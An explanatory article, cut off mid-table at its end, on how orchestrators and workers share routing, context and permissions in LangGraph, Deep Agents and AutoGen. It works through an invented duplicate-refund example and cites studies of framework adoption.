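# Orchestrators and Workers in Deployed AI Agent Frameworks

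## What is an orchestrator, and what does it control?

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents, each built around a language model, work on the same job. In many of these systems, one agent or ordinary program, called the orchestrator, decides which agent works next and on what. The agents that carry out its tasks are its workers. Developers can write the coordinating code themselves or use a framework, a software library with ready-made parts for defining and connecting agents. Examples include LangGraph (from LangChain), AutoGen (from Microsoft), CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Anthropic has also published accounts of its research systems, in which a lead agent starts other agents and assigns them tasks.

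An orchestrator may control only part of what its agents do. It may select the next agent while other software determines what that agent can read. It may assign an agent to issue a refund but have no control over whether the money leaves the account. The extent of its control depends on how the developers have connected the agents and on how each agent works.

### How an agent works

A language model receives text and returns text. Its context is everything it receives in one call, including instructions, earlier messages, and the results of earlier actions. The model retains no memory of the job between calls, so other software has to put whatever the model should consider into the context.

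A model also cannot look up a payment or send an email by itself. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how tools make this possible. A tool is a function, such as a database query, that the developer makes available and describes in the prompt. The model writes a call to the function with suitable parameters. The surrounding software, or runtime, executes the call because it holds the function's code and the credentials for the service the function uses.

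An agent is a model that the runtime runs in a loop:

1. The runtime assembles the context and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, for instance a request to list the charges on an account.
3. If it is a tool call, the runtime checks whether this agent may use the tool, executes the call and adds the result to the context.
4. The runtime calls the model again, and so on until the model gives a final answer or the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps.

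*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes the same loop as a series of functions. At step t, the agent has a memory mₜ and receives an observation xₜ. It retrieves the relevant context, cₜ = φ(xₜ, mₜ), and reasons over it, rₜ = R(xₜ, cₜ). It then makes a plan for the goal g, P(g, rₜ, cₜ), and chooses an action uₜ from that plan. A tool executes the action and returns a result oₜ. The last step updates the memory to mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ), where hₜ is the observation, action and result together. The model does the reasoning and planning, but φ, which selects what the model sees, and ψ, which determines what the system keeps for later, can be ordinary code that a developer wrote in advance.

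Writers define "agent" differently. Weber counts any component that takes a prompt and gives a response, even one that makes a single call and has no tools. This definition is looser than the one based on the loop above, so some systems qualify as "multi-agent" that other writers would call a chain of model calls.

### Orchestrators, workflows, routers and peers

An invented customer-service case helps distinguish the designs. A customer writes to an online shop that has charged them twice for one order, asking for a refund of one charge and when the parcel will arrive. The shop runs three workers: a billing agent that can read charges, a refund agent that can pay out money, and a delivery agent that can read shipment records.

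An orchestrator might read the message and send the billing agent to look for a double charge. If the billing agent reports two $60 charges for the same order, the orchestrator has the refund agent return one of them. It can ask the delivery agent for the date at any point, even while the billing agent is still working, because the date doesn't depend on the other agents' results. When all the results are in, the orchestrator writes the reply. Each time it picks an agent or decides that the job is finished, it makes a routing decision.

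Frameworks also call the orchestrator a supervisor, a manager or a lead agent. A worker started by a lead agent is often called a "subagent". The orchestrator's duties are much the same under each name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: choosing a worker for each part of the task, giving each worker the relevant part of the context, combining the results, and retrying or rerouting when a worker fails. *InconLens* (2026) adds that the orchestrator monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. Usually the worker reports back and the orchestrator answers the user, but in a handoff the worker takes over the conversation and answers directly.

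The shop could also have built its system as a fixed workflow, in which the developer sets the order of steps in advance: check billing, issue a refund if there is a duplicate charge, look up the delivery, and write the reply. Weber allows such a sequence to contain conditional branches, provided that no model composes it during the job. A request for a delivery date would still go through the billing check unless the developer had written a branch for that case. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) likewise distinguishes true orchestration from systems that run their steps in sequence with little oversight, which it compares to simple pipelines.

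A one-time router reads the incoming message, matches it to one of its predefined tasks, starts the worker for that task, and then stops. Weber finds this design in products sold as "copilots", assistants that operate an existing application such as an office suite, and puts them at two agent calls per task, one for the router and one for the worker. The double-charge message is hard for such a system to handle because it contains two requests, and the refund has to wait for the billing check. The router doesn't run again after the check to read the result and choose the next agent.

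In a group of peers, no agent holds the central position. The agents divide the task among themselves and coordinate through votes, auctions or a "blackboard", a form of shared state, meaning data that several agents can read or write. The billing agent would post its finding on the blackboard, and the refund agent would read it and act on it.

In the orchestrator-worker design, unlike the workflow and the router, a model decides during the run how many model calls to make. Weber distinguishes a variant, planner-executor, in which workers send feedback to the planner, which then revises its plan. Weber considers Anthropic's Research feature close to this variant, although the feature's developers call it orchestrator-worker. The difference matters little for locating control, because a central agent makes the routing decisions in both designs.

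An orchestrator can itself be a program, which blurs the line between orchestrators and fixed workflows. Suppose the shop's code keeps a list of the customer's open requests and repeatedly starts whichever agent has the right tools for the next one. No model chooses anything, but the program is orchestrating because the order of work is decided during the job, whereas a fixed workflow follows a predefined diagram. Designs can also be nested, as in one system in Weber's survey for choosing manufacturing equipment. It has a router at the user-facing level, and one of the workers behind the router is a workflow of several model calls.

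### Routing decisions, context and permissions

Two systems with the same diagram, an orchestrator in the middle and workers around it, can distribute control very differently. To see how, one has to locate the routing decisions, the context that each agent receives, and the permissions. A permission is whatever the runtime lets an agent do, through its tools, its credentials and any approval rules. Fixed code, a model's output or a person can settle each of them, as the shop shows:

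| | Fixed code | A model's output | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing decision | The program always runs the delivery agent after the billing agent | The orchestrator's model names the refund agent as next | An employee picks the next agent from a menu |
| Context | The program copies the whole conversation to every worker | The orchestrator's model writes the refund agent a short task message | An employee edits the task message before it goes out |
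| Permission | The refund tool rejects any amount above $100 | A second model reviews each refund, and the runtime blocks those it turns down | An employee approves each payment |

The second model in the bottom row is a guardrail, a check on an agent's input, output or tool call that can stop the run. Weber notes that developers can add guardrail agents to any of these architectures without changing it.

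Real systems mix the columns, sometimes within a few lines of code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes a sample program with a supervisor and four workers: a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. A model picks which worker acts next, but the developer hard-coded the return to the supervisor after each worker's turn. The tester therefore cannot pass its findings straight to the coder.

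The same example shows how code limits a model's choice to options that somebody wrote down. If the shop's list is "billing, refund, delivery, finish", the orchestrator cannot bring in a human employee, because the list has no such option. If the model names a fraud department anyway, the runtime has no agent to start under that name. The model can still choose wrongly from the list, for example by picking the refund agent before the billing agent has confirmed the second charge. To prevent this, a developer can narrow the options further and offer the refund agent only once the billing record shows a duplicate.

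Context is harder to restrict this way because the orchestrator's model writes the task message as free text, rather than choosing from a few names as it does when routing. It might write "return $60 for the second charge", or it might omit the charge number or ask for both charges to be refunded. Code can restrict the message too, for example by making the model fill in a form with a charge number and an amount, but then the worker doesn't receive any information that the form has no field for.

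Permissions interact with the other two. The shop's orchestrator has no tool for paying out money, but it chooses when the refund agent runs and writes the text that agent works from. If the refund agent acts on that text without checking the charges, and the runtime executes whatever the refund agent requests, the orchestrator controls the payment in practice. If an employee must approve each call to the refund tool, the same routing decision produces only a request.

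### How common central control is

Many sources describe central control as the usual design, but they offer little data to support this. *InconLens* calls centralized systems "one of the most widely used architectures in practice" without giving a figure. Weber writes that centrally controlled architectures dominated in 2025.

The claim about 2025 rests on a count of published case studies of multi-agent systems deployed on one framework platform, in which orchestrator-worker and one-time router designs were the most frequent. The source cited for this count is a web page Weber published in 2025, an automatic analysis of the architectures in LangChain's case studies. Weber's paper gives neither the number of cases nor the share of each design. It also groups the two designs together, so a reader cannot tell how many of the systems had an orchestrator that stayed in charge after the first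 choice. The paper's own survey of 22 systems cannot support the claim, because the systems are included as illustrations. A single author classified them from published descriptions, many of them by vendors, and the paper states that "no frequency claims follow" from the collection.

Vendor case studies are a skewed sample. LangChain compiled *Case studies*, its list of companies using LangGraph, from public sources. It describes the entries as success stories and invites companies to send in more, but companies that tried the framework and gave up have little reason to submit an entry. The list, which includes Klarna, Uber and J.P. Morgan, records each company's industry and use case but not the system's architecture, so anyone who wants to count orchestrators has to infer them from blog posts and talks.

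Better evidence on deployed systems comes from outside the vendors. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. It uses only the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One system for insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent works freely within these steps but cannot change their order. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

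This is in tension with the idea that model-run orchestrators dominate, though the two findings do not strictly conflict. Weber's count covers only multi-agent systems, while the interview cases include single agents, and a predefined workflow can also contain a step in which a model routes. Still, in the cases Pan and colleagues studied, developers made most of the big routing decisions. Their sample is also skewed, because it grew out from the researchers' professional contacts, most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas, and company policy determined who could take part. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence.

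By contrast, a model does the delegating in the coding agents of four major providers. Weber found that these agents share one architecture, a loop in which the main agent reasons, acts and delegates work to subagents, with no fixed limit on the number of calls. Four providers are a small sample, but their products are mainstream. Central control of some kind therefore seems common, and whether code or a model exercises it seems to vary with the type of product.

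### What framework popularity measures

Many deployed systems do not use a framework. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had written their own implementation that calls the model provider directly. They gave three reasons: frameworks fitted badly with their internal infrastructure, the basic agent loop is simple enough to write oneself, and some companies' security policies forbid certain outside libraries. Two teams had started with a framework, CrewAI in one case, but stopped using it for production. In the survey, however, 61% of deployed systems used a framework, most often LangChain or LangGraph (25%). The interviews and the survey reached different people, so the gap may reflect differences in recruitment as much as in engineering.

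Studies of GitHub, where most open-source developers publish their code, cover far more projects. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,575 agent projects from the period up to July 2025. It counts how many used each framework, based on the topic labels developers attach to their projects and the files that list each project's dependencies. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tracks 15 framework repositories up to March 2026 and counts the people who contributed code to each. Stars, in the table below, are bookmarks that GitHub users give to a project.

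| Framework | Stars, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | Projects using it, of 1,575 (Wang and colleagues) | Code contributors, March 2026 (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 119,000 | 105 | 5,362 |
| MetaGPT | 59,200 | 2 | 257 |
| AutoGen | 51,400 | 22 | 869 |
| CrewAI | 40,000 | 19 | 645 |
| LangGraph | 20,600 | 26 | 607 |

MetaGPT, a framework that models a team of agents on a software company, had nearly three times as many stars as LangGraph but appeared in two projects, compared with LangGraph's 26. Wang and colleagues give lower star counts for both frameworks in their text than in their table, but the ranking is the same. They also report that 96% of the most-starred quarter of projects combine two or more agent frameworks. That would be close to 380 projects, which is hard to reconcile with the ten leading frameworks' total of only 199 uses in the whole sample. The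 96% figure may include tools outside the ten.

Stars are misleading, partly because giving one takes a single click and no commitment. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 alone, when demonstrations of it spread on social media. Zhang and colleagues also flagged stars that showed at least two of three suspicious signs, which were an account no more than a week old, an empty profile, and a burst of 50 or more stars in an hour. They flagged 27.7% of the stars of Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, 16.8% of AutoGPT's, and 5.9% of the OpenAI Agents SDK's. A flag does not prove that anybody bought the stars, since a real wave of interest can produce the same signs.

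Contributor counts are harder to inflate, but they measure who helps build a framework. A bank that runs LangGraph for its customers but contributes no code is not counted. Zhang and colleagues say that their data exclude downloads and production deployments. The project counts by Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring actual use, but they cover only public code, and a student's weekend project counts as much as a product with a million users.

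*A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) examined 42,267 code changes and 4,731 resolved issues in eight framework repositories. It covers how developers maintain the frameworks and has no data on who deploys them. Its one finding on orchestration is that about 10% of the reported issues concerned agent coordination, compared with 22% for bugs and 14% for infrastructure.

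## How does a LangGraph supervisor choose the next agent and pass on context?

A LangGraph supervisor is an agent whose tools represent its workers, and its model chooses the next worker by calling the matching tool. The code inside the tool determines what the worker sees, and LangChain has published two designs. In the older design, `create_supervisor` from the langgraph-supervisor package, the supervisor and its workers share one message history. In the newer subagents pattern, each worker starts with a fresh context that normally holds only its task. As of November 2026, LangChain's *Migrate from langgraph-supervisor* describes the package as no longer actively maintained and directs developers to the subagents pattern. The older design is still useful to know because existing code depends on it and it shows more explicitly how LangGraph moves control between agents.

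### Nodes, edges and state

LangChain's *Graph API* describes a LangGraph program as a graph with three kinds of parts. The state is data that the whole graph shares, such as the list of messages so far. Nodes are functions that read the state and return updates to it. A node can call a model, run an entire agent or contain only ordinary code. Edges determine which node runs next.

Some edges are fixed, for instance "after the billing agent, always run the supervisor". Others are conditional, meaning a function inspects the state and returns the name of the next node. A node or a tool can also return a `Command`, as the supervisor's tools do. This object updates the state and names the next node at the same time.

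The state consists of named slots, and each slot has a reducer, a rule for merging updates. By default a new value replaces the old one, but message lists usually have a reducer that appends. If the shop's state holds an order number and the customer's message, and the billing agent returns one new message, the state then holds the same order number and two messages. Nodes can write to any slot, including those outside their declared input, so the graph alone doesn't stop a delivery agent from overwriting the order number.

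LangGraph runs the nodes in rounds called super-steps. Nodes that run in parallel share a round, and the run ends when no node has anything left to do. It also stops with an error after a set number of rounds, which is 10,007 by default in current versions. A delegation takes two rounds, one for the supervisor and one for the worker, so the default allows about 5,000 delegations. This limit eventually stops an endless loop, but it is too high to stop a supervisor from wasting twenty turns.

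### One supervisor cycle

A tutorial from 2025 shows the older design at work. LangChain built a supervisor with two workers, a research agent that can search the web and a math agent that can add, multiply and divide. The user asks for the 2024 GDP of the United States and of New York state, and for the state's share. The run goes like this:

1. The supervisor's model receives its instructions, the user's question and two tools, `transfer_to_research_agent` and `transfer_to_math_agent`.
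2. The model calls `transfer_to_research_agent`.
3. The tool's code does no research. It adds a note to the message history that the transfer succeeded, and returns a `Command` that names the research agent as the next node.
4. The graph runs the research agent on the shared history. The agent searches the web and reports both GDP figures.
5. A fixed edge leads back to the supervisor. Its model reads the history, which now includes the figures, and calls `transfer_to_math_agent`.
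6. The math agent calculates the share, and another fixed edge returns control to the supervisor. This time the model writes an answer instead of calling a tool, and the run ends.

The developer set the list of workers, their tools and the edges that lead back to the supervisor in advance. The model chose which worker to call, in what order, and when to stop. LangChain points out that removing the return edges turns the system into a router, because the workers then answer the user directly.

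Instructions fall between the two, since the developer writes them but the model may not follow them. LangChain told the research agent not to do any math, yet the agent's report included New York's share, "roughly 7.7%", next to the two figures. It may have copied the percentage from a search result. The supervisor called the math agent anyway. Although the research agent could ignore an instruction, it had no way to skip the return to the supervisor.

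The transfer tools in this run have no field for a task, so the supervisor picks a worker without telling it what to do, and the worker infers its job from the conversation. LangChain also shows a variant in which the supervisor's model must write a task description. This variant uses `Send`, a LangGraph object that gives a node its own input in place of the shared state, so the worker reads only the description. In the variant's example run, the model asked the research agent for both GDP values and told it to cite its sources, which the user had not requested. It left out the question about New York's share, presumably because that was the math agent's job.

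### The settings that decide who sees what

`create_supervisor` builds such a graph automatically. Three of its settings affect what the agents see and how many of them can run at once. LangChain's *create_supervisor* gives their current defaults:

| Setting | Default | Effect of the default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| `output_mode` | `last_message` | Only a worker's final message enters the shared history | `full_history` adds all the worker's messages, including tool calls and their results |
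| `add_handoff_messages` | `True` | The history keeps each transfer call and its confirmation | `False` leaves them out |
| `parallel_tool_calls` | `False` | The supervisor can call one worker at a time | `True` allows several at once |

The last setting works only with OpenAI and Anthropic models. With other models, the developer has to use the prompt to ask for one call at a time. A related setting, `add_handoff_back_messages`, can add a similar pair of notes when a worker returns control.

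`output_mode` limits a worker's output but not its input. According to PyPI's *LangGraph Multi-Agent Supervisor*, the default transfer tool passes on the supervisor's full message history. To pass less to a worker, a developer has to write a custom tool.

The transfer notes may do some harm. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, Fu-Hinthorn (2025) reports that the first version of the supervisor did poorly on LangChain's simulated customer-service tasks. Its score rose by nearly 50% after the developers hid the transfer notes from the workers, let the supervisor forward a worker's answer unchanged, and tried other names for the transfer tools. Fu-Hinthorn doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, and the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Even so, it is odd that the supervisor still keeps the notes in the history by default.

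### The double charge under create_supervisor

Suppose the shop uses `create_supervisor` with the default settings, except that no notes are added when a worker returns control. The customer asks for a refund and a delivery date for order 7731. The billing agent's lookup tool returns two $60 charges, 1041 (settled) and 1042 (pending). The bank has not yet collected a pending charge and may drop it without a refund.

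In the table, "transfer" means the supervisor's call and the confirmation that follows it. Each agent also sees its own instructions and tools.

| Step | Agent | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisor | The customer's message | Calls the billing agent |
| 2 | Billing agent | The customer's message and the billing transfer | Looks up the charges and reports: "Order 7731 has two $60 charges. Number 1042 is a duplicate." |
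| 3 | Supervisor | The customer's message, the billing transfer and the billing report | Calls the refund agent |
| 4 | Refund agent | The customer's message, the billing transfer and report, and the refund transfer | Pays out $60 and reports the refund |
| 5 | Supervisor | The customer's message and the transfers and reports for billing and refund | Calls the delivery agent |
| 6 | Delivery agent | The same history, plus the delivery transfer | Looks up the shipment and reports: "Arrives Friday." |
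| 7 | Supervisor | The customer's message, all three transfers and all three reports | Writes the reply |

The billing agent saw that charge 1042 was pending but left this out of its report. The lookup result never entered the shared history, so neither the supervisor nor the refund agent, which both read that history, could find out. If the bank drops the charge after the refund, the customer will have paid nothing for the order.

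LangChain describes a common failure in which a worker does the necessary work but leaves the results out of its final message. The supervisor is unlikely to detect the omission, because a report with a missing fact looks complete. For example, a worker could write "No duplicate found" after a lookup that returned a single charge or after one that failed with an error.

With `full_history`, the supervisor and the refund agent would both have the word "pending" in their context, though their models could still fail to use it. The history would also be longer for every agent. The delivery agent would receive the charge records too, and the supervisor would process them again on every later turn.

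One advantage of a shared history is that a later agent can restore a fact another agent left out, if it appears in any agent's report. In the GDP run, the research agent reported that the US figure was a projection. The math agent omitted this, but the supervisor restored it in the final answer.

Information can also get lost when the supervisor rewrites the workers' reports for the user. Fu-Hinthorn compares this to a game of telephone and blames it for most of the supervisor's errors in the tests. The package therefore offers an optional `forward_message` tool that lets the supervisor pass on a worker's last message word for word. The tool wouldn't help much in the refund case, because the reply has to combine the refund with the delivery date.

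### Supervisors that manage supervisors

A worker in `create_supervisor` can be a supervisor with its own workers. The package's documentation on PyPI has an example with a research team and a writing team, each with two agents. The developer builds a supervisor for each team, names each team's graph, and passes both graphs to a third `create_supervisor` call. The top-level supervisor can transfer to `research_team`, but it has no tool for calling that team's math agent directly.

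Each added level of supervision shortens the record again. If the shop puts the billing and refund agents in a team with its own supervisor, that supervisor receives each agent's final message, but the top-level supervisor receives only the team's final message. That message might read "Refunded $60 for a duplicate charge", and it arrives after the refund has been made. Only the team's supervisor gets a turn between the billing check and the refund, when it could ask about the status of the charge. The top-level supervisor had that turn in the flat design.

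The subagents pattern also supports hierarchies. For developers migrating their code, LangChain considers it simplest to flatten the hierarchy and give one supervisor a tool for each worker, provided the workers are independent. If a group of workers needs its own coordination, a tool can run a mid-level agent with its own workers.

### Workers as tools

In the subagents pattern, the main agent also has a tool for each worker, but calling one doesn't move the graph to another node. The tool's code starts the worker, waits for it to finish and returns the result. The main agent keeps control throughout, so the graph needs no edge to return control to it.

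In the basic version that LangChain recommends as the replacement for `create_supervisor`, the main agent's model writes one piece of text and passes it to a tool that calls a worker. The worker starts with only this text and its own instructions. When the worker finishes, the tool returns the text of the worker's last message. By default, the worker keeps no memory between calls. The main agent can call several workers in one turn.

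The double charge then looks like this:

| Step | Agent | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main agent | The customer's message | Calls two workers at once, with the tasks "Check order 7731 for a duplicate charge" and "Find the delivery date of order 7731" |
| 2 | Billing agent | Only the first task | Looks up the charges and reports that number 1042 is a duplicate |
| 2 | Delivery agent | Only the second task | Looks up the shipment and reports: "Arrives Friday." |
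| 3 | Main agent | The customer's message, its two calls and the two reports | Calls the refund agent with the task "Refund $60 for charge 1042, a duplicate" |
| 4 | Refund agent | Only that task | Pays out $60 and reports the refund |
| 5 | Main agent | The customer's message, its three calls and the three reports | Writes the reply |

The word "pending" still gets lost because the billing agent returns only its last message. The main change is that the delivery agent no longer sees a billing dispute unrelated to its task, while the refund agent now depends entirely on one sentence from the main agent. If the main agent's model wrote "1041" by mistake, the refund agent would have no billing report to check it against.

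Because the tool is ordinary code, the developer can change what the worker receives and what the supervisor gets back. The code can add the conversation so far to the worker's input, or a piece of state such as the customer's account number. If the worker's reports lack detail, LangChain suggests either telling the worker in its instructions exactly what to include or having the code attach extra data to the result. For the shop, code that always attaches the charge records would be safer, because it doesn't depend on the billing agent's model to include them.

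Running a worker inside a tool function makes it harder to inspect during a run. LangGraph can't detect the worker from the graph, so the command for reading a graph's saved state doesn't return the worker's state. A developer who needs that state has to call the worker from a node instead. A worker's tool can still pause the whole run to wait for a person's approval or an outside service, and the run later resumes.

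### Deep Agents

Deep Agents is a LangChain package with built-in support for the subagents pattern, planning and file storage. Its main agent calls every worker through a single tool, `task`, and the model fills in the worker's name and a description of the job. According to LangChain's *Subagents*, every deep agent also gets a "general-purpose" worker unless the developer replaces it or turns it off. This worker has the same tools as the main agent, and its purpose is to keep the main agent's context short rather than to add expertise. For example, it can make ten web searches and return one summary.

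Developers can set each worker to one of two modes. In isolated mode, the default, the worker receives only the task description. In fork mode, which is still in beta, it also receives the main agent's conversation history and instructions. In LangChain's example, an agent reviews a code change, finds two security problems, and assigns a worker to draft comments on "the two issues found above". A forked worker already has the findings and can start writing, while an isolated worker has to review the code again.

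Fork mode restores much of the sharing in `create_supervisor`, but only for the workers that need it. It wouldn't fix the shop's refund problem, because a forked refund agent would receive the main agent's history, which includes the billing agent's report but not the lookup behind it.

A fixed format for the report would help more. Deep Agents lets the developer define fields that a worker's result must contain, and the main agent receives the result in that format. If the billing agent has to give a number, an amount and a status for each charge, it can't leave out the status of a pending charge, though it can still enter the wrong one.

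Another beta feature lets the main agent's model write a short program that starts workers in loops and branches, instead of calling them one by one. For example, the program can start one reviewer for every file in a folder. Code then makes the individual routing decisions, but the model writes that code during the run. LangChain notes that the word "workflow" in the user's request encourages the agent to delegate this way.

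### What LangChain now recommends

In late 2025, LangChain's *langgraph-supervisor* recommended calling workers as tools "for most use cases" because this gives developers more control over what each agent sees. LangChain was still updating the old package then to keep existing code working, but by November 2026 it no longer actively maintained it. LangChain's *Multi-agent* points developers who want the pattern ready-made to Deep Agents. LangChain also cautions that many jobs don't need a team of agents. In a January 2026 post on the company's blog, Runkle advises starting with a single agent and adding tools before adding agents.

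LangChain's stated reason is about design, and the company doesn't back it with a measurement. Fu-Hinthorn tested the old supervisor against a single agent and against a group of peer agents that hand the conversation to one another, but left the comparison with agents as tools for later. The main source of error in those tests also remains, because the main agent still rewrites its workers' reports for the user. LangChain's migration guide doesn't mention a replacement for `forward_message`.

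The old package already let developers control context through custom transfer tools, so the biggest change is the default. Under `create_supervisor`, a worker sees the whole conversation unless the developer restricts it, whereas under the subagents pattern it sees only its task unless the developer adds more. Developers who overlook this setting are therefore more likely to give workers too much context with `create_supervisor` and too little with subagents.

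Neither design stops the model from calling the refund agent before the billing check. LangChain recommends building a custom graph for systems that combine agents with fixed routing or validation. The shop could make the billing check a node and follow it with a few lines of code that read the duplicate charge's status. A conditional edge would then lead to the refund agent only if the charge had settled.

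## What does the group-chat manager in AutoGen control?

The group-chat manager in AutoGen chooses which agent speaks next, but it doesn't write that agent a task or choose what it reads. All the agents share one conversation, and each receives every message the others send. In LangGraph's subagents pattern, by contrast, each worker starts with a private context.

AutoGen originally implemented group chat with a `GroupChat` object, which held the participants and their messages, and a `GroupChatManager`, which ran the conversation. A later rewrite of the framework replaced them with `SelectorGroupChat`. Microsoft no longer adds features to AutoGen, but its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, still offers group chat.

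### The original GroupChat

AG2 is a fork of AutoGen, meaning a separate project that grew out of a copy of its code. AG2's *GroupChat* describes how the original design works:

1. The manager selects an agent.
2. The agent writes a message and sends it to the manager.
3. The manager broadcasts the message to all the other agents.
4. The cycle repeats until an agent ends the chat or the chat reaches its maximum number of rounds.

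In one of AG2's examples, the agents must turn 3 into 13. One agent adds 1, one subtracts 1, one doubles and one halves, while a fifth supplies the starting number. The manager could give turns to the agents that double, add, double and subtract, which produces 6, 7, 14 and 13. Each agent finds the latest number in the conversation, so the manager never tells it which number to use.

By default, a model chooses the next speaker. The developer can instead have the manager go through the agents in a fixed rotation, pick one at random, or ask a person at every turn. The model relies on a short description of each agent. If the developer hasn't written one, the manager uses the agent's own instructions, which AG2 warns may be a poor substitute. The agents don't see each other's descriptions unless the developer turns on a setting that shares them at the start.

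The model might reply with two names, or with none. According to Microsoft's *agentchat.groupchat*, the manager then prompts the model again, up to twice by default, with added rules for choosing one name. If that also fails, the turn goes to the next agent in the developer's list. If the online shop lists its agents as billing, refund and delivery, a failed selection after the billing agent's turn would bring in the refund agent, regardless of what the billing agent had found.

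Function calls can also restrict which agent speaks next. In the original AutoGen, one agent can propose a function call that another executes. A filter, on by default, then limits the next speaker to agents that have the function.

### How SelectorGroupChat picks a speaker

`SelectorGroupChat` has the same shared conversation, and the team object does the manager's job. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* and the reference page Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* describe one turn as follows:

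1. The team lists the candidates. By default, it leaves out the agent that has just spoken.
2. It fills in a prompt with the candidates' names and descriptions and the conversation so far.
3. It sends the prompt to a model. The default prompt presents the task as a role-play game and asks for the name of the next role and nothing else.
4. It checks that the model has named a participant. The model gets three attempts by default. After that, the previous speaker gets another turn, or the first participant does if no agent has spoken yet.
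5. The chosen agent takes one step, such as a tool call, and the team broadcasts its response to the others.
6. The team checks the stopping condition and starts again if the chat hasn't met it.

The fallback in step 4 can select the agent that step 1 excluded. If the shop's refund agent spoke last and the model fails to name anyone, the refund agent speaks again. It can see in the conversation that it has already paid the refund, but the chat has no rule against paying twice.

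The selector's model also can't end the job, because it can only choose from a list of agents. The developer has to set a separate stopping condition, and without one (or a limit on turns) the chat runs indefinitely. In Microsoft's example, the chat stops after 25 messages or when a message contains the word "TERMINATE". The planning agent decides when the work is done, and has instructions to write that word once all the tasks are complete. A different agent could also end the run by writing it.

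That example has a planning agent, a web search agent and a data analyst, all running on GPT-4o with mock tools that return prepared data. The user asks which Miami Heat basketball player scored the most points in the 2006–2007 season, and how much his rebounds changed between the next two seasons. The planning agent splits the question into four tasks and assigns each to an agent by name. The search agent takes several turns to find the player, Dwyane Wade, and his rebound totals of 214 and 398. The analyst calculates a rise of about 86%, and the planning agent writes the answer.

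The planning agent assigns tasks only by posting messages in the chat, even though it looks like the orchestrator. In its custom prompt, Microsoft tells the selector's model to make sure the planning agent has assigned tasks before other agents start. No code enforces this, so the model could give the analyst a turn first.

### Moving the choice from the model to code

AutoGen offers several ways to limit or replace the model's choice:

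| Control | What the code settles | What the model still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Selector function | The next speaker | The speaker, but only on turns when the function returns no name |
| Candidate function | Which agents are eligible this turn | One of the eligible agents |
| Transition graph, in the original `GroupChat` | Which agents may follow each agent | One of the permitted agents |
| `GraphFlow`, an experimental team type | The order of agents, with any branches and loops | No speakers, though an agent's wording can trigger a branch |

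In Microsoft's example, a short selector function picks the planning agent to speak next after every turn by another agent. After the planning agent's own turn, the function returns nothing and the model chooses the next speaker. The planning agent therefore checks each result before the work continues, which requires extra model calls.

A selection function can also override the plan the agents have agreed on. AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows* shows a team that has to find a recent paper about GPT-4 and suggest uses for it in software. The planner proposed that a "scientist" agent do the literature search, and the user approved. The selection function gave the turn to the engineer anyway, because the developer had programmed it to pick the engineer after every approval. This happened to help, because only the engineer could write the code for the search.

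The candidate function in Microsoft's example worked less well. The code had the planning agent speak first, and the planner assigned tasks to both other agents. After a single search, which had found only the player's name, the function offered all three agents as candidates. The model picked the analyst. The analyst was instructed to ask for any data it had not seen, but it called its calculator with 432 and 527, two numbers that appear nowhere in the conversation, and reported a change of 22%.

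The function then brought back the planning agent, since both workers had spoken. The planner noticed that something was missing and assigned the tasks again, and the second attempt gave the correct 86%. This run used the default prompt, which has no instruction to wait for the planner, so the prompt may also have contributed to the error. The function checked whether each agent had taken a turn, not whether the data had arrived. The planner could discard a wrong percentage, but a refund agent that acted too early would already have paid out the money.

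A person can also be a participant. Microsoft's example adds a `UserProxyAgent`, which passes on what the user types, and a selector function that asks for the user's approval after the planning agent speaks. The function looks for the letters "APPROVE" anywhere in the reply, so a user who types "I disapprove" would let the run continue. A developer who copies this example for anything important should replace the text search with a proper yes-or-no choice.

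### Limits on turns don't limit reading

These controls don't change who receives the messages. AG2 has an example with three teams of three agents, in which each agent holds a secret number of chocolates and the teams must add up the total. A transition graph lets ordinary members pass the turn only within their own team, while team leaders can also pass it to one another. Every message goes to all nine agents, so an ordinary member of team A reads what team B says even though it can't speak directly after a team B member.

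The chocolate numbers are secret at first because each one is in an agent's own instructions, which the manager doesn't broadcast. Agents also keep their own tools. Sharing a conversation therefore doesn't let the delivery agent make refunds or see the refund agent's instructions.

Nesting one AutoGen team inside another doesn't separate their conversations either. According to Microsoft, the inner team receives all the outer team's messages, and everyone in the outer team receives the inner team's messages. This avoids the loss of information between levels of a LangGraph hierarchy, but every agent has to read more.

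### The double charge in a group chat

If the shop uses `SelectorGroupChat` with its default settings, it needs a fourth participant, a reply agent, because the selector only returns names and can't write to the customer. The reply agent ends its message with the word that stops the chat.

The customer's request and the charges are the same as before, with charge 1041 settled and charge 1042 pending. Before each turn, the selector's model reads the whole conversation and chooses which agent goes next.

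| Turn | Speaker | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Billing agent | The customer's message | Looks up the charges; the tool's output becomes its message: "1041, $60, settled. 1042, $60, pending." |
| 2 | Refund agent | The customer's message and the charge records | Pays out $60; the tool's confirmation becomes its message |
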